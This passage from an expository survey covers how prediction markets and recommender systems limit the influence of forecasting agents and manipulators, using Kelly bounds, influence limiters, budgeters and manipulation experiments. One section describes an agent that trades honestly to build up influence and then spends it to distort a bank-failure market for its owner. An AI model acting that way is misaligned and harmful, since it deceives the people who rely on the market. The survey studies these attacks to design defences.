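Both bounds depend on wealth staying inside the market. If an owner can top up an agent after every loss, the agent gets a new chance to do harm each time. Each refill that restores a wiped-out agent to a 1% share lets it add up to 0.010 to the market's log loss, or about 1 in total after a hundred refills. A trader who arrives with nine times as much money as everyone else combined starts with a 90% share and can add 2.30 without any refills. Withdrawals cause the opposite problem, because an agent whose owner takes out the winnings every month never gains the influence it has earned.

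Kalshi and Polymarket let traders deposit money, so a large balance may reflect a good record or just a rich owner. An operator who wants influence to depend on accuracy alone can instead assign each forecaster a weight based on past accuracy. Chen and Vaughan describe a standard algorithm for this, Weighted Majority, which makes each weight proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the forecaster's total loss so far and η is a learning rate that the operator chooses. If all traders start with equal wealth, their wealth shares in the Kelly market follow the same formula, with log loss and η = 1. A lower η makes the weights respond more slowly to both skill and luck. Nobody can buy weight in such a system, but if every new account starts with some, an owner can gain more by opening duplicate accounts.

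The guarantees are weaker if traders don't bet the full Kelly amount. Many bettors stake only a fraction of it, because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing wildly. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λ times the trader's own belief plus (1 − λ) times the market price. The market price is then an average of the traders' own beliefs, each weighted by λ times the trader's wealth.

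An agent that bets a larger fraction of Kelly than other traders has more influence on the price than its share of the wealth suggests. If an agent with 10% of the wealth bets full Kelly while everyone else bets one-fifth of it, the agent's belief has a 36% weight in the price. With 1% of the wealth, its weight is still 4.8%. The harm bound then compares the market with the others' blended beliefs, which already contain the agent's error, so it gives little indication of how good the price would have been without the agent. An overconfident agent could plausibly trade among cautious people, and in that case its starting share should be smaller than the table implies.

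Fractional betting also makes the market price depend more on recent results than on older ones. In a second simulation with 100 agents, now betting one-fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept moving up and down long after the event's observed frequency had settled. It behaved like an average in which a result's weight falls by 4% each round, so a result from 25 rounds earlier counted about a third as much as the latest one.

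An agent can use its own record to choose λ. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest treating the agent's forecast and the market price as two experts and shifting weight towards whichever does better. An agent that starts with half its weight on each can lose at most half its wealth. To justify giving the market price a lot of weight, they cite an online sports prediction contest in which the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

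The harm bound holds even if the agent in question does not follow the Kelly rule. Any stake it can afford is the Kelly bet for some belief, so the bound also covers irrational and malicious agents, as long as the other traders bet full Kelly and nobody can borrow. But the bound assumes that the other traders would have held the same beliefs without the agent. If they see its price and revise their forecasts, its error spreads to those forecasts, and the bound does not include that effect.

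The agents must also disagree for wealth to move between them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes an LMSR market in which ten language-model agents start with $100 each and carry their wealth through 50 questions, so the accurate ones end up with larger budgets. Their stakes are smaller than Kelly bets. For example, an agent with a confidence of 0.8 spends 20% of its wealth when the price is 0.6, while the Kelly stake would be 50%. The agents are all right or all wrong on a question far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. A budget tied to the record does very little on the questions they all get wrong, because there is no more accurate agent to receive the money.

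Finally, a record grows only when questions resolve, so a question about the year 2040 gives the operator no information about the agent until 2040. In the Kelly market, each question resolves before the next one opens. But if a platform keeps its own weights and has 100 questions open at once, a new agent with a 1% weight could distort all of them before the first one resolves. The extra log loss could then reach 100 × 0.010, or about 1.

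### Saving up influence for one question

Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound limits only the total harm across all questions, so an agent can gain influence on unimportant questions and use it to do harm on an important one.

Suppose an agent starts with 1% of the wealth in a Kelly market and knows the answers to seven minor questions, perhaps because it reads an official data feed before anyone else. The other traders think each event has a 50% chance. Each question doubles the ratio of the agent's wealth to theirs, so after all seven the ratio has risen from 1:99 to 128:99, and the agent holds 56% of the money.

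The eighth question is whether a bank will fail, and the other traders correctly believe the chance is 80%. The agent's owner wants people to think the bank is safe. The agent stakes everything on NO, and the price falls from 0.80 to 0.35.

If the bank fails, the agent loses all its money, and the market's log loss on this question is 0.83 higher than it would have been without the agent. But the agent had reduced the market's log loss by 0.82 on the seven minor questions, so the net damage is 0.010, the maximum the bound allows. The owner loses only the original 1% stake, because the agent won the rest of the money from other traders on the minor questions.

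The bound gives an error in a minor market the same weight as an equal error in a market that thousands of depositors are watching. Examining the record could not have revealed the plan, because until the eighth question the agent traded exactly as an honest, well-informed agent would.

A fixed cap on influence over any single question helps. If the agent's weight in one market could never exceed 10%, the price of the bank question would have fallen only to 0.72. But the cap would have equally limited an honest agent that knew the bank had secured a rescue. An operator could also keep a separate budget for each subject, so that success with weather questions would not give an agent more influence over elections. Each budget would then be based on fewer results, so good agents would take longer to gain influence.

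### The influence limiter

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) proposes limiting each participant's influence based on their record, in systems that people can influence without paying. Its setting is a recommender system, which uses other people's ratings to predict whether someone will like a film or an article. Sellers have a reason to submit false ratings, and they can often create as many accounts as they like.

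A year later the two summarized the method in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. Each rater has an allowance for damage, which starts at a small amount c/n. For every item, the algorithm does the following:

1. It starts from the current prediction of how much the target user will like the item.
2. When a new rating arrives, it calculates how far that rating would move the prediction, and how much the move would increase the error if it were in the wrong direction.
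3. If this possible damage exceeds the rater's allowance, it shrinks the move until the damage fits.
4. When the target user rates the item, it works out how much the move reduced or increased the error, and raises or lowers the rater's allowance by that amount.

The allowance grows quickly for someone who is consistently right. Suppose the algorithm measures error as the square of the difference between the prediction and the result (1 for liked, 0 for disliked), and a new rater has an allowance of 0.01. Every item starts with a prediction of 0.50, and the rater's opinion would raise it to 0.90. If the user disliked the item, a move that large would increase the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81, which is far more than 0.01. The algorithm therefore lets the prediction rise only to 0.51. If the user always likes the items, the sequence is:

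| Item | Allowance before the rating | Prediction after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.413 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.628 | 0.90 |

The allowance roughly doubles with each of the early successes, and by the eighth item the rating has its full effect. Over the first seven items, the rater reduces the total squared error by 0.62, compared with 1.68 if there were no limit. The difference of 1.06 is the improvement lost by guarding against a rater who turned out to be honest.

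No identity can cause net damage of more than c/n, so an attacker with n fake identities cannot cause more than c in total. Resnick and Sami prove that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). This bound is logarithmic because of the doubling, so making the starting allowance ten times smaller delays a good rater by only three or four more items.

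They also prove that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Over a short run, a lucky guesser looks the same as an informed rater, so a system that limits the guesser must also limit the informed rater until enough results are in. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of false identities would have to ignore every rater.

A rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly, since only accurate ratings increase the allowance. But a rater can still save up an allowance and then use it to do harm. After seven correct ratings, the rater in the table has an allowance of 0.628, enough to push a bad product from 0.50 to 0.94. Resnick and Sami chose to allow this. They contrast their method with Wagman and Conitzer's proposal for voting systems, which limits how far each participant can change any one result.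 Limiting net damage instead lets them give informative raters more influence over time and discard less of what those raters know.

The limiter also counts only the immediate change in a prediction. If a false rating leads the system to misread later ratings, the limiter does not deduct the resulting errors from the attacker's allowance. Resnick and Sami say that such attacks are possible but difficult in markets, and easier in recommender systems, where attackers can often predict how the algorithm will respond.

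A prediction market that uses the LMSR nearly applies this rule automatically, provided traders cannot add money, because they lose money when they increase the log loss and earn money when they reduce it. However, each false identity in the LMSR needs its own money, while the recommender system gives each one a free starting allowance, so its designer has to guess n.

### Budgeting against every outcome that is still possible

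It is also unclear how much of its budget an agent has already used when many of its positions are unresolved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise answer in an unusual setting, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm simulates a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are computer programs, eventually including every program that runs reasonably fast. Almost all of them are useless, so the algorithm has to limit how much each can lose.

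A component called the Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose. Suppose a trader has an allowance of $10. Each day the Budgeter considers every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what has been proved so far. For each assignment, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a world, it calculates how much money the trader would have left after earlier trades and how much today's order would lose. If the loss would exceed the money left in any world, the Budgeter scales down the whole order until the trader could afford it in all of them.

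For example, the trader has bought 5 shares of statement S at 60 cents, for $3, and now wants 20 shares of statement R at 50 cents, for $10. Before the new order, the trader has $12 if S is true, because the 5 shares pay $5, and $7 if S is false. In the worst case, both statements are false, and the trader would lose $10 on the new order with only $7 to cover it. The Budgeter therefore cuts the order to 14 shares, which cost $7. If someone had already proved that at least one of the statements is true, S would have to be true whenever R is false. The trader would then have $12 to cover the $10 loss, and the Budgeter would allow the full order.

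A trader cannot use profits on an open question to fund new bets, because it lost money on that question in at least one world that has not been ruled out. This rule handles slow questions more strictly than the Kelly market does, and it works even for questions that never resolve. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that using worlds allows even unprovable statements to have non-zero probabilities.

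The Budgeter bases its calculation on the trader's original orders, before any scaling. If those orders would have lost the full allowance in any world that was possible at the time, the trader can never trade again, even if the statements later turn out in its favour. The trader in the example gets its 14 shares but is barred from trading from the next day.

The algorithm can do this because it runs a separate copy of every trader for each whole-dollar allowance. A copy with an allowance of $14 would place the full order and keep trading. The algorithm multiplies the orders of trader number k with an allowance of $B by 2^(−k−B), so the $1 copy of the first trader on the list gets a weight of 1/4, and the $1 copy of the tenth gets 1/2,048. With these weights, the largest possible losses of all the copies add up to only $2, although there are infinitely many copies.

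The algorithm then sets each day's prices so that, in any world, the traders' combined order can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no fast program can therefore make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This guarantee applies in the long run, and the prices can be badly wrong for a long time first. The researchers call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

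The Budgeter's test is more practical than the rest of the construction, and an exchange or an agent's owner could apply it to real orders. For unrelated yes/no questions with one position in each, the worst case is that every bet loses, so the test only requires adding up the stakes. Linked questions are harder because the code has to work out which combinations of outcomes are possible, and 30 yes/no questions have more than a billion combinations. The test also lets a trader put all its confirmed winnings into a single order, so it needs a separate cap on each question to prevent an agent from saving up influence.

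## Models and simulations of a trader who wants to move the price

The calculations so far keep other traders' beliefs fixed while a manipulator trades. Real traders learn from the price, and a sudden rise may convince them that somebody has good news. The damage a manipulator can do therefore depends on what other traders suspect and whether they have the money and motive to respond.

### What the other traders know

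*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) models a manipulator who cares only about the final price. An example would be a researcher who is awaiting a tenure decision while a market trades on whether their paper will reach a certain number of citations. The researcher wants the price as close to $1 as possible and does not mind losing money to get it there.

The model has two traders and a market scoring rule, the family of formulas that includes the LMSR. The honest trader receives a private signal about the event and trades for profit. The manipulator has no signal but can trade as if they had one. Both know the possible signals and their probabilities, so each can infer from the other's trade which signal that trader has or claims to have. A manipulator who trades last can push the price as high as they like. The harder case is when the manipulator trades first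 and the honest trader responds.

In Huang and Shoham's model, the honest trader ignores the manipulator's trade if the motive behind it is public, as when a drug company trades in a market on a flu outbreak. If the motive is secret, the manipulator pretends to have the highest possible signal, and the honest trader believes it. If the honest trader merely suspects manipulation, always claiming the highest signal can backfire, so the manipulator claims one chosen at random from several of the highest.

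For example, suppose the first trader has very good news 10% of the time, which justifies a price of 0.90; fairly good news 30% of the time, which justifies 0.70; and bad news the rest of the time. The second trader has no information and would price the event at 0.50, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the first trader is a manipulator.

If manipulators always claimed very good news, 71% of such claims would be false, and the second trader would cut the price from 0.90 to 0.61. A manipulator would then do better by claiming fairly good news, which nobody would doubt. In equilibrium, the manipulator claims very good news 64% of the time and fairly good news 36% of the time, and either claim leaves the price at 0.65.

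| What the second trader believes about the first | Final price after the manipulator's trade |
|---|---|
| Certainly a manipulator | 0.50 |
| 20% chance of a manipulator | 0.65 |
| Certainly honest | 0.90 |

Suspicion limits the distortion, but it also hurts honest traders, because the price falls back to 0.65 even when someone really has very good news.

### A price-change limit with early stopping

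Huang and Shoham propose a remedy for the secret case, where the distortion is largest. Everyone trades repeatedly in a fixed order, and no trade may move the price by more than L. Each honest trader moves the price as far towards their own estimate as the limit allows.

A trader who moves the price by less than L has brought it to their own estimate, so other traders can work out the signal behind it. A trader who moves it by the full L shows only that their signal is at least (or at most) some value.

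The limit alone only delays the manipulator, who can keep pushing the price up until it is as high as it would have been without a limit. But expressing a false, extreme signal takes many small moves, so the honest traders will usually have revealed their signals first. The operator therefore stops the market once all but one of the traders have revealed their signals.

Suppose each of two traders has a signal between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the probability of the event given both signals is (S1 + S2 + 2) / 4. The honest trader's signal is 0, and the manipulator pretends to have a signal of 1. The correct price is 0.50, because the manipulator knows nothing. Without a limit, the manipulator moves the price to 0.75. The honest trader believes the manipulator's signal is 1, calculates (1 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 0.75, and leaves the price there.

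With L = 0.05, the market goes as follows:

1. The manipulator moves the price from 0.50 to 0.55. The honest trader infers that the other signal is at least 0.2, which makes it 0.6 on average.
2. The honest trader now estimates the probability at (0.6 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 0.65 and moves the price as far as allowed, to 0.60.
3. The manipulator moves it to 0.65. The honest trader learns nothing new, because anyone with a signal of 0.2 or more would have done the same.
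4. The honest trader still estimates 0.65 and does not trade. This reveals the honest signal, and the operator stops the market at 0.65.

The error falls from 0.25 to 0.15. If the operator let trading continue, the price would reach 0.75 within three more moves. A smaller limit helps a little but takes longer:

| Limit on each move | Price when the market stops | Error | Turns taken |
|---|---|---|---|
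| None | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.175 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 14 |

No limit can bring the stopping price below 0.625 here. Even after a tiny first move upwards, the honest trader infers that the signal is above 0, and signals above 0 average 0.5. The order of trading matters more than the size of the limit. If the honest trader goes first, they leave the price at 0.50, which reveals their signal, and the market stops at the correct price.

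### How well the rule works in simulation

Huang and Shoham simulated the rule with two to four traders and 100 possible signals between −1 and 1. They drew the signals from truncated normal distributions with a mean of −0.8, 0 or 0.8 and a variance of 1, 0.1 or 0.01, and tried limits from 0.01 to 0.50. They present detailed results only for two traders.

On average, the early-stopping price was closer to the correct price than the final price of an unstopped market was, whatever the limit. In the best cases, which had small limits, the error was 10% as large. The rule worked best when honest signals were tightly clustered far below the signal the manipulator pretended to have.

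A variation on the example above shows the effect of clustering. Suppose signals have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the honest trader's signal is −0.8. The correct price is 0.10, and a manipulator who feigns a signal of 1 would move the price to 0.55 in an unlimited market. With L = 0.05, the manipulator's first move, to 0.15, implies only that the manipulator's signal is at least −0.6. Signals much above −0.6 are very rare, so the honest trader guesses that it is −0.56 and moves the price to 0.16. That move is smaller than L, so the market stops with an error of 0.06 instead of 0.45.

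The gains mostly disappeared when honest signals averaged 0.8, since honest traders then behave much like the manipulator. The manipulator also distorts the price less in that case. For example, if the price starts at 0.90, feigning a signal of 1 raises it only to 0.95.

In most simulated markets, a small enough limit made the manipulator the last to reveal a signal more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% when there was no limit. The exceptions were again the markets where honest traders had high signals. When the manipulator was not last, stopping early made almost no difference to the price. The number of rounds grew exponentially as the limit shrank, but under the most accurate limits the market often settled completely in fewer than ten rounds. Very small limits sometimes reduced accuracy, because an honest trader's capped move could be too small to reveal anything while the manipulator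 kept pushing the price.

Huang and Shoham prove that when nobody is manipulating, a market with a price-change limit L still reaches the correct price if trading continues to the end and L is at least the biggest change that any one trader's signal can make to the estimate. With a smaller limit, two traders can get stuck pushing the price up and down without learning anything from each other.

Stopping early loses information. If the first trader in the uniform example has a signal of 1, the correct price is 0.75, but the market still stops at 0.65, an error of 0.10. When the extreme signal is false, the rule removes an error of the same size. Huang and Shoham found a negligible average loss in simulated markets without a manipulator, mostly because extreme signals are rare under a normal distribution. The rule would be less suitable for markets on a takeover or a court ruling, where one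 person may well have decisive news.

The stopping rule would also be hard to use on a live exchange. The operator has to know how likely each signal is to tell when a trader has revealed one, and traders have to take turns until the operator stops them. Someone with two accounts could probably defeat the rule, because one account's false signal would already be in the price by the time only the other account's signal remained. Huang and Shoham also assume that the manipulator uses the same strategy as in a market that isn't stopped early, and do not work out whether a manipulator who expected early stopping would trade differently.

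### Manipulators as a source of profit

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who has a target price and dislikes deviations from it in proportion to the square of the distance. The other traders do not know the target, but they know its average and how much it varies. The average target does not affect prices, because the other traders expect the manipulator's push and offset it. More uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the profits of informed traders.

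They adapt a model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the contract's value given that total. Informed traders hide their orders among others that carry no information. If there is one informed trader and the uninformative orders double in size, that trader does best by doubling their own orders too. Their expected profit doubles, and the price is exactly as accurate as before.

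Accuracy improves if the extra profit leads more people to do research. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 cents for the value of a contract and 5,000 contracts for uninformative orders. Under Kyle's formulas, a single informed trader expects to make $500, while two with the same information would expect $236 each. If the research costs $300, only one person does it, and the price has a typical error of 14 cents. If a manipulator's unpredictable trades then raise the standard deviation of uninformative orders to 10,000 contracts, two informed traders would expect $471 each and three would expect $289 each. A second person therefore does the research, but not a third, and the typical error falls to 12 cents.

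This is an average over many possible manipulators, and a particular manipulator can still distort a particular price. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that buying more raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. But he claims that the mere possibility of such trades attracts enough informed money to make prices more accurate overall. He adds that this is not an absolute guarantee, because the theory makes assumptions.

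Several of the assumptions matter for limits on agents. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, assumes that traders are risk-neutral and can choose how much effort to put into gathering information. Risk-neutral traders will bet heavily against a manipulator if they expect to profit, but ordinary traders may be unwilling to take the risk or may not have the money. More effort must also be able to uncover more information about the question, because otherwise higher profits cannot improve the forecast.

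Huang and Shoham reply that the result depends on everyone knowing the mean and variance of the manipulator's target. They find it unsurprising that traders who know the average push can cancel it on average, and note that the result does not cover market scoring rules. The first objection seems the most important for forecasting agents. Traders who have dealt with manipulators for years may know well how they behave, but they have no such experience with a newly released agent. Laboratory evidence from Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) also suggests that single-minded, well-funded manipulators can destroy the information in a market's prices.

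*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that most of the literature concludes that manipulation need not make prices less accurate. The paper models a different scheme, in which a trader takes a position in a prediction market and then trades the underlying asset to change the price that settles the contract. The scheme takes money from other traders in the prediction market and makes the asset's own price less informative. Position limits are a natural defence against this scheme, as they are against traders who vote on how their own market resolves.

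### Traders who have both information and a motive

Hanson's argument leaves open how an honest insider can convince other traders that they are not a manipulator. Traders can safely ignore the manipulator in Huang and Shoham's model, who knows nothing. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) gives the harder example of a drug company trading in a flu market. If a government buys vaccine according to the market's forecast, the company can profit either by trading on what it knows or by pushing the forecast up. But traders who ignore the company may be ignoring the trader who knows most about the coming flu season.

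In their model, Alice trades first on an LMSR, then Bob trades, and the market closes. Alice receives an outside payment that rises with the final price. Both traders have private signals in the model, but for simplicity, suppose Bob has no information. Alice's signal is either high, meaning the event has a 70% chance, or low, meaning it has a 30% chance. The starting price is 0.50, b is 1000, and each extra cent on the final price is worth $10 to Alice.

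If Alice has a low signal but convinces Bob that it is high, the final price rises by 40 cents, which is worth $400 to her. Moving the price to 0.70 when the correct level is 0.30 costs her an average of $339 compared with trading honestly. Because lying is profitable for her, Bob cannot trust a price of 0.70.

If Bob knows about the payment, Alice can still prove that she has a high signal by moving the price to 0.73. This would cost her $400 if her signal were low, as much as she could hope to gain, but with a high signal, going past 0.70 costs her only about $2. Bob therefore concludes that her signal is high and moves the price back to 0.70, the correct price for a high signal.

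Chen and colleagues prove exactly when Alice can separate herself from a liar in this way. For each signal, they calculate the highest price she would set to convince Bob that her signal is high. Full information is possible if and only if that price is at least as high for a high signal as for a low one. This is always true if Alice's and Bob's signals are independent, but it can fail if they are correlated, because what Alice gains by persuading Bob then depends on her own signal. In a later version, Chen and Gao note that information can also be lost in other equilibria of the same game, but argue that the ones with full information are more natural.

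The situation is worse if Bob does not know whether Alice has an outside payment. An unpaid Alice with a high signal moves the price to 0.70. A paid Alice with a low signal can imitate her, which costs her $339 and gains her $400. Chen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium loses some information if the payment is large enough, which in this example means more than $8.47 for each cent of price.

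This result seems to conflict with Hanson and Oprea's finding that uncertainty about a manipulator can make prices more accurate. But the model used by Chen and colleagues has only two traders with fixed information, so nobody can respond to Alice by doing more research. Their result applies best to questions on which a few insiders know nearly everything. It also suggests that disclosing to traders who stands to gain from a price can sometimes protect that price better than a cap.

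A budget limit, which Chen and colleagues do not consider, can even do harm here. Alice needs $616 to move the price from 0.50 to 0.73, but with a limit of $200 she can raise it only to 0.591. Faking a high signal at that price costs her only $147 more on average than trading honestly within the limit, so Bob has no reason to believe her at any price she can afford to reach.

### Caps on the traders who correct a price

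Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on informed traders being able to bet more when a manipulator distorts the price. In the Kyle example, the first informed trader typically orders 5,000 contracts, and the two later traders order about 7,100 each. A limit of 1,000 contracts per trader would restrain the manipulator but also prevent most of the informed traders' response.

The LMSR shows the cost directly. Suppose a manipulator has pushed a price from its correct level of 0.50 to 0.80. Returning it to 0.50 costs 1000 · ln(0.80 / 0.50), or about $470, so with a budget limit of $200 it takes three traders:

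| | Money spent | Price afterwards | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | $200 | 0.655 | $173 |
| Second trader | $200 | 0.536 | $48 |
| Third trader | $70 | 0.500 | $3 |
| One trader without a limit | $470 | 0.500 | $223 |

Together, the three traders make the same $223 as one trader with no limit, but each has to discover that the price is wrong. If that research costs $60, an unlimited trader will do it and return the price to 0.50. Under the cap, the first trader will still do it, but the second won't spend $60 to make $48, so the price stays at 0.655. The cap reduces accuracy less if research is cheap or if later traders can safely copy the first.

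A cap that applies to everyone still makes this particular distortion harder to create. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 costs $916, so the manipulator needs five accounts to create a distortion that three traders can remove. For an unlikely event, pushing the price up costs less than pushing it back down, so the manipulator needs fewer accounts than the number of traders needed to correct the price.

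A price-change limit restricts how fast traders can correct a price, rather than how much they can spend correcting it. With L = 0.05, a single trader needs six trades to bring the price from 0.80 to 0.50, and the manipulator can reverse each one before the next. Each time the price falls to 0.75, the manipulator spends $223 to return it to 0.80, with an expected loss of $79 because the event has only a 50% chance of happening. A manipulator with a fixed budget must eventually stop, but one who can keep adding money can hold the price for as long as they are willing to pay.

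### A large trader with a fixed belief

Unlike these models, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* uses an agent-based simulation with many traders who learn at different speeds. Each simulated trader follows simple rules, and the simulation measures how much money a whale needs to distort a price and how long the distortion lasts.

In the main experiment, 100 ordinary traders start with between $100 and $1,000 each. At every step, each of them:

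1. receives a noisy signal of the true value, which itself drifts at random;
2. updates their belief to a weighted average of the signal and their previous belief, with more weight on the previous belief if they are stubborn;
3. places the order that maximizes their expected utility given their money, current holdings and attitude to risk, ignoring its effect on the price.

The simulation then matches buyers and sellers at random and updates the price by the rule

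new price = old price + λ · (net demand / total order volume)

where λ is the largest change possible in one step.

The whale believes that the value is 0.60, ten cents above where the true value starts, and never changes its mind. The researchers varied its share of the total money in steps of 10 percentage points and ran 100 simulations of 100 steps for each share. They found that the whale needed about 40% of the money, about 67 times what the average trader had, to cause a meaningful error. Because the whale has no outside reason to move the price, it is a better model of a mistaken forecasting agent than of a manipulator.

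### Why the error depends on the share of capital

The researchers also derive a formula for the error. It assumes traders with logarithmic utility, who place Kelly bets, so the price settles at the same wealth-weighted average of beliefs as in the market that Beygelzimer and colleagues studied. If the whale has a fraction ρ of the money and a belief W, and the other traders believe the true value, η, on average, buy and sell orders balance at a price m such that

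m − η = ρ · (W − η)

The error in the price is the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in its belief.

The 40% threshold depends on the mild error that the researchers gave their whale, so it is not a general safe level. By the formula, a whale with 40% of the money and a belief that is 10 cents too high shifts the price by 4 cents. An agent that puts the probability at 0.95 when it is really 0.50 needs only 9% of the money to shift the price by the same amount.

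A shift of 4 cents is also hard to notice in a noisy market. In the researchers' tests without a whale, the price typically differed from the true value by 7 to 30 cents, depending on the traders' characteristics. To reduce this noise, they used better-informed traders in the whale experiment. They point out, however, that a small error can matter a great deal near 0.50, where it may change which candidate journalists call the favourite.

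The formula assumes that nobody holds any contracts yet, and the price error it predicts lasts as long as the whale keeps its belief and its share of the money. In the simulations, where traders build up positions, the distortions faded. Well-informed traders made more money when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But the model fixes the number of traders and the quality of their information, so these profits cannot attract new traders or pay for better research. The model may therefore underestimate how well a real market would recover.

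### When other traders follow the price

The simulations are less reassuring if traders treat the price as evidence. The researchers call this herding and represent it by a number h between 0 and 1. When forming a new belief, a trader with h = 0.25 gives 25% weight to the market price and 75% to their own estimate.

In a market where the whale had 30% of the money, small and moderate herding barely slowed the recovery. Very strong herding could make the price swing back and forth, and at h = 1 the error also took longer to fade. Stubborn traders also slowed the correction because they gave little weight to new signals. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) tests recovery in real markets and also includes a model. In that model, traders learn from a manipulated price, and later trades only partly undo the change.

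Herding can make the distortion larger even where it barely affects the speed of recovery. Suppose ordinary traders' beliefs are an equal average of the market price and the true value. They then trade like bettors who stake half the Kelly amount, so a whale with 30% of the money has a 46% weight in the price, and a 10-cent mistake in its belief moves the price by 4.6 cents instead of the 3 cents it would without herding. If everyone else copies the price, nobody bets against the whale, and the only stable price is the whale's belief.

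### The case for limits on whales

The researchers recommend considering limits on trade sizes or total budgets, mainly in election markets. They are partly concerned that a distorted price could influence voters or donors, and they mention a French trader's large bets on Donald Trump in 2024. They acknowledge that the effect of market prices on elections is unproven and describe their approach as precautionary.

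The simulation's assumed price rule leaves out market depth. If every order is a buy order, the price rises by λ whether the orders total $100 or $1 million. The model therefore cannot show what a particular dollar limit would do on Polymarket or Kalshi, and its estimates of how long a distortion lasts depend on λ. The formula for the size of the error is more robust because it uses only the point at which orders balance, which does not depend on λ. It still assumes that everyone, including the whale, bets by the same rule and ignores their own effect on the price, but a manipulator who does not care about profit would bet more than that rule implies.

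The formula supports limiting each trader's share of the money in the market. A trader with 5% of the money could shift the balanced price by less than 5 cents, however wrong their belief. The case for a maximum order size is weaker, since none of the simulations included one and a whale could split a large order into many small ones. A limit on each trader's share, like a budget limit, does not stop copies of one agent from trading together, and eight copies with 5% each would distort the price as much as the 40% whale.

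## Experiments that pushed prices in markets of human traders

In the models, how long a distortion lasts depends on assumptions about the other traders' beliefs and money. Researchers can also measure it directly by buying contracts for reasons unrelated to the event and tracking the price. Early tests suggested that prices recover within hours. In the largest test so far, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, an estimated 56% of a small push remained in the price after 60 days.

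### Random pushes on Manifold

Manifold is a website where users write their own questions and trade on them, mostly in a play currency called mana. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 of its yes/no markets into three groups. In one group they bought YES until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, in another they bought NO until it had fallen by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Because the assignment was random, a lasting difference between the groups has to come from these trades.

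They chose markets that were at least a week old, had at least 10 traders and had at least 30 days left to run. They excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana to move by 5 points, which was $2 at Manifold's exchange rate. The average market had attracted 27 traders, so these markets were much thinner than a presidential election market on Polymarket.

Users could not turn mana back into dollars, but they could donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, and Manifold ranked them by their earnings. The prices were good forecasts despite the play money. Events priced at around 40% happened about 40% of the time. Bots that look for mispriced contracts do a large part of the trading on Manifold, so the effect of a push could last only if neither bots nor people corrected it.

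Manifold's pricing method helps price changes persist. An automated market maker sets prices with a version of the fixed-product formula that Polymarket once used, so the price stays where the last trade left it until somebody trades again. On an order book, market makers can withdraw or change their offers without waiting for a trade.

### How much of the push remained

The price gap between the YES and NO groups started at about 10 points and then shrank as follows. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors Rasooly and Rozzi report.

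| Time after the push | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval | Share of the push remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 69% |
| 60 days, all markets | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 56% |
| 60 days, unresolved markets only | 5.9 | 3.6 to 8.1 | 59% |

Traders undid a quarter of the push in the first week and only another 6% in the next three weeks. The 7-day result is the most reliable because it is precise and the researchers chose it in advance as their main comparison. They added the 60-day measurement only after seeing how strong the effect was at 30 days. It still rules out a full recovery, but the true share of the push remaining could be from about 30% to 80%.

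Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations offer one possible explanation for why traders would leave a profitable mispricing uncorrected for two months, even if it fooled none of them. In their baseline market, 11 risk-averse traders have 100 units of money each, and their beliefs about the event's probability are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.55. None of the traders changes their beliefs in response, yet together they undo only 40% of the push, because the potential profit from correcting the rest is too small to justify the added risk.

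With 61 traders, there is more money to trade against the push, and the traders undo 82% of it. If all 11 traders believe the probability is 0.50, they undo 52%. Traders undo less of the push when they learn from the price. When they give the market price 60% of the weight in forming their beliefs, they undo only 26%, and when they rely on it completely, they undo none.

### Which markets recovered faster

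Rasooly and Rozzi expected prices to recover faster in markets with more traders and more activity, and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gave traders a second estimate to compare with the price. The table shows how much of the original 10-point gap remained after one week. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

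| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature | Gap without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
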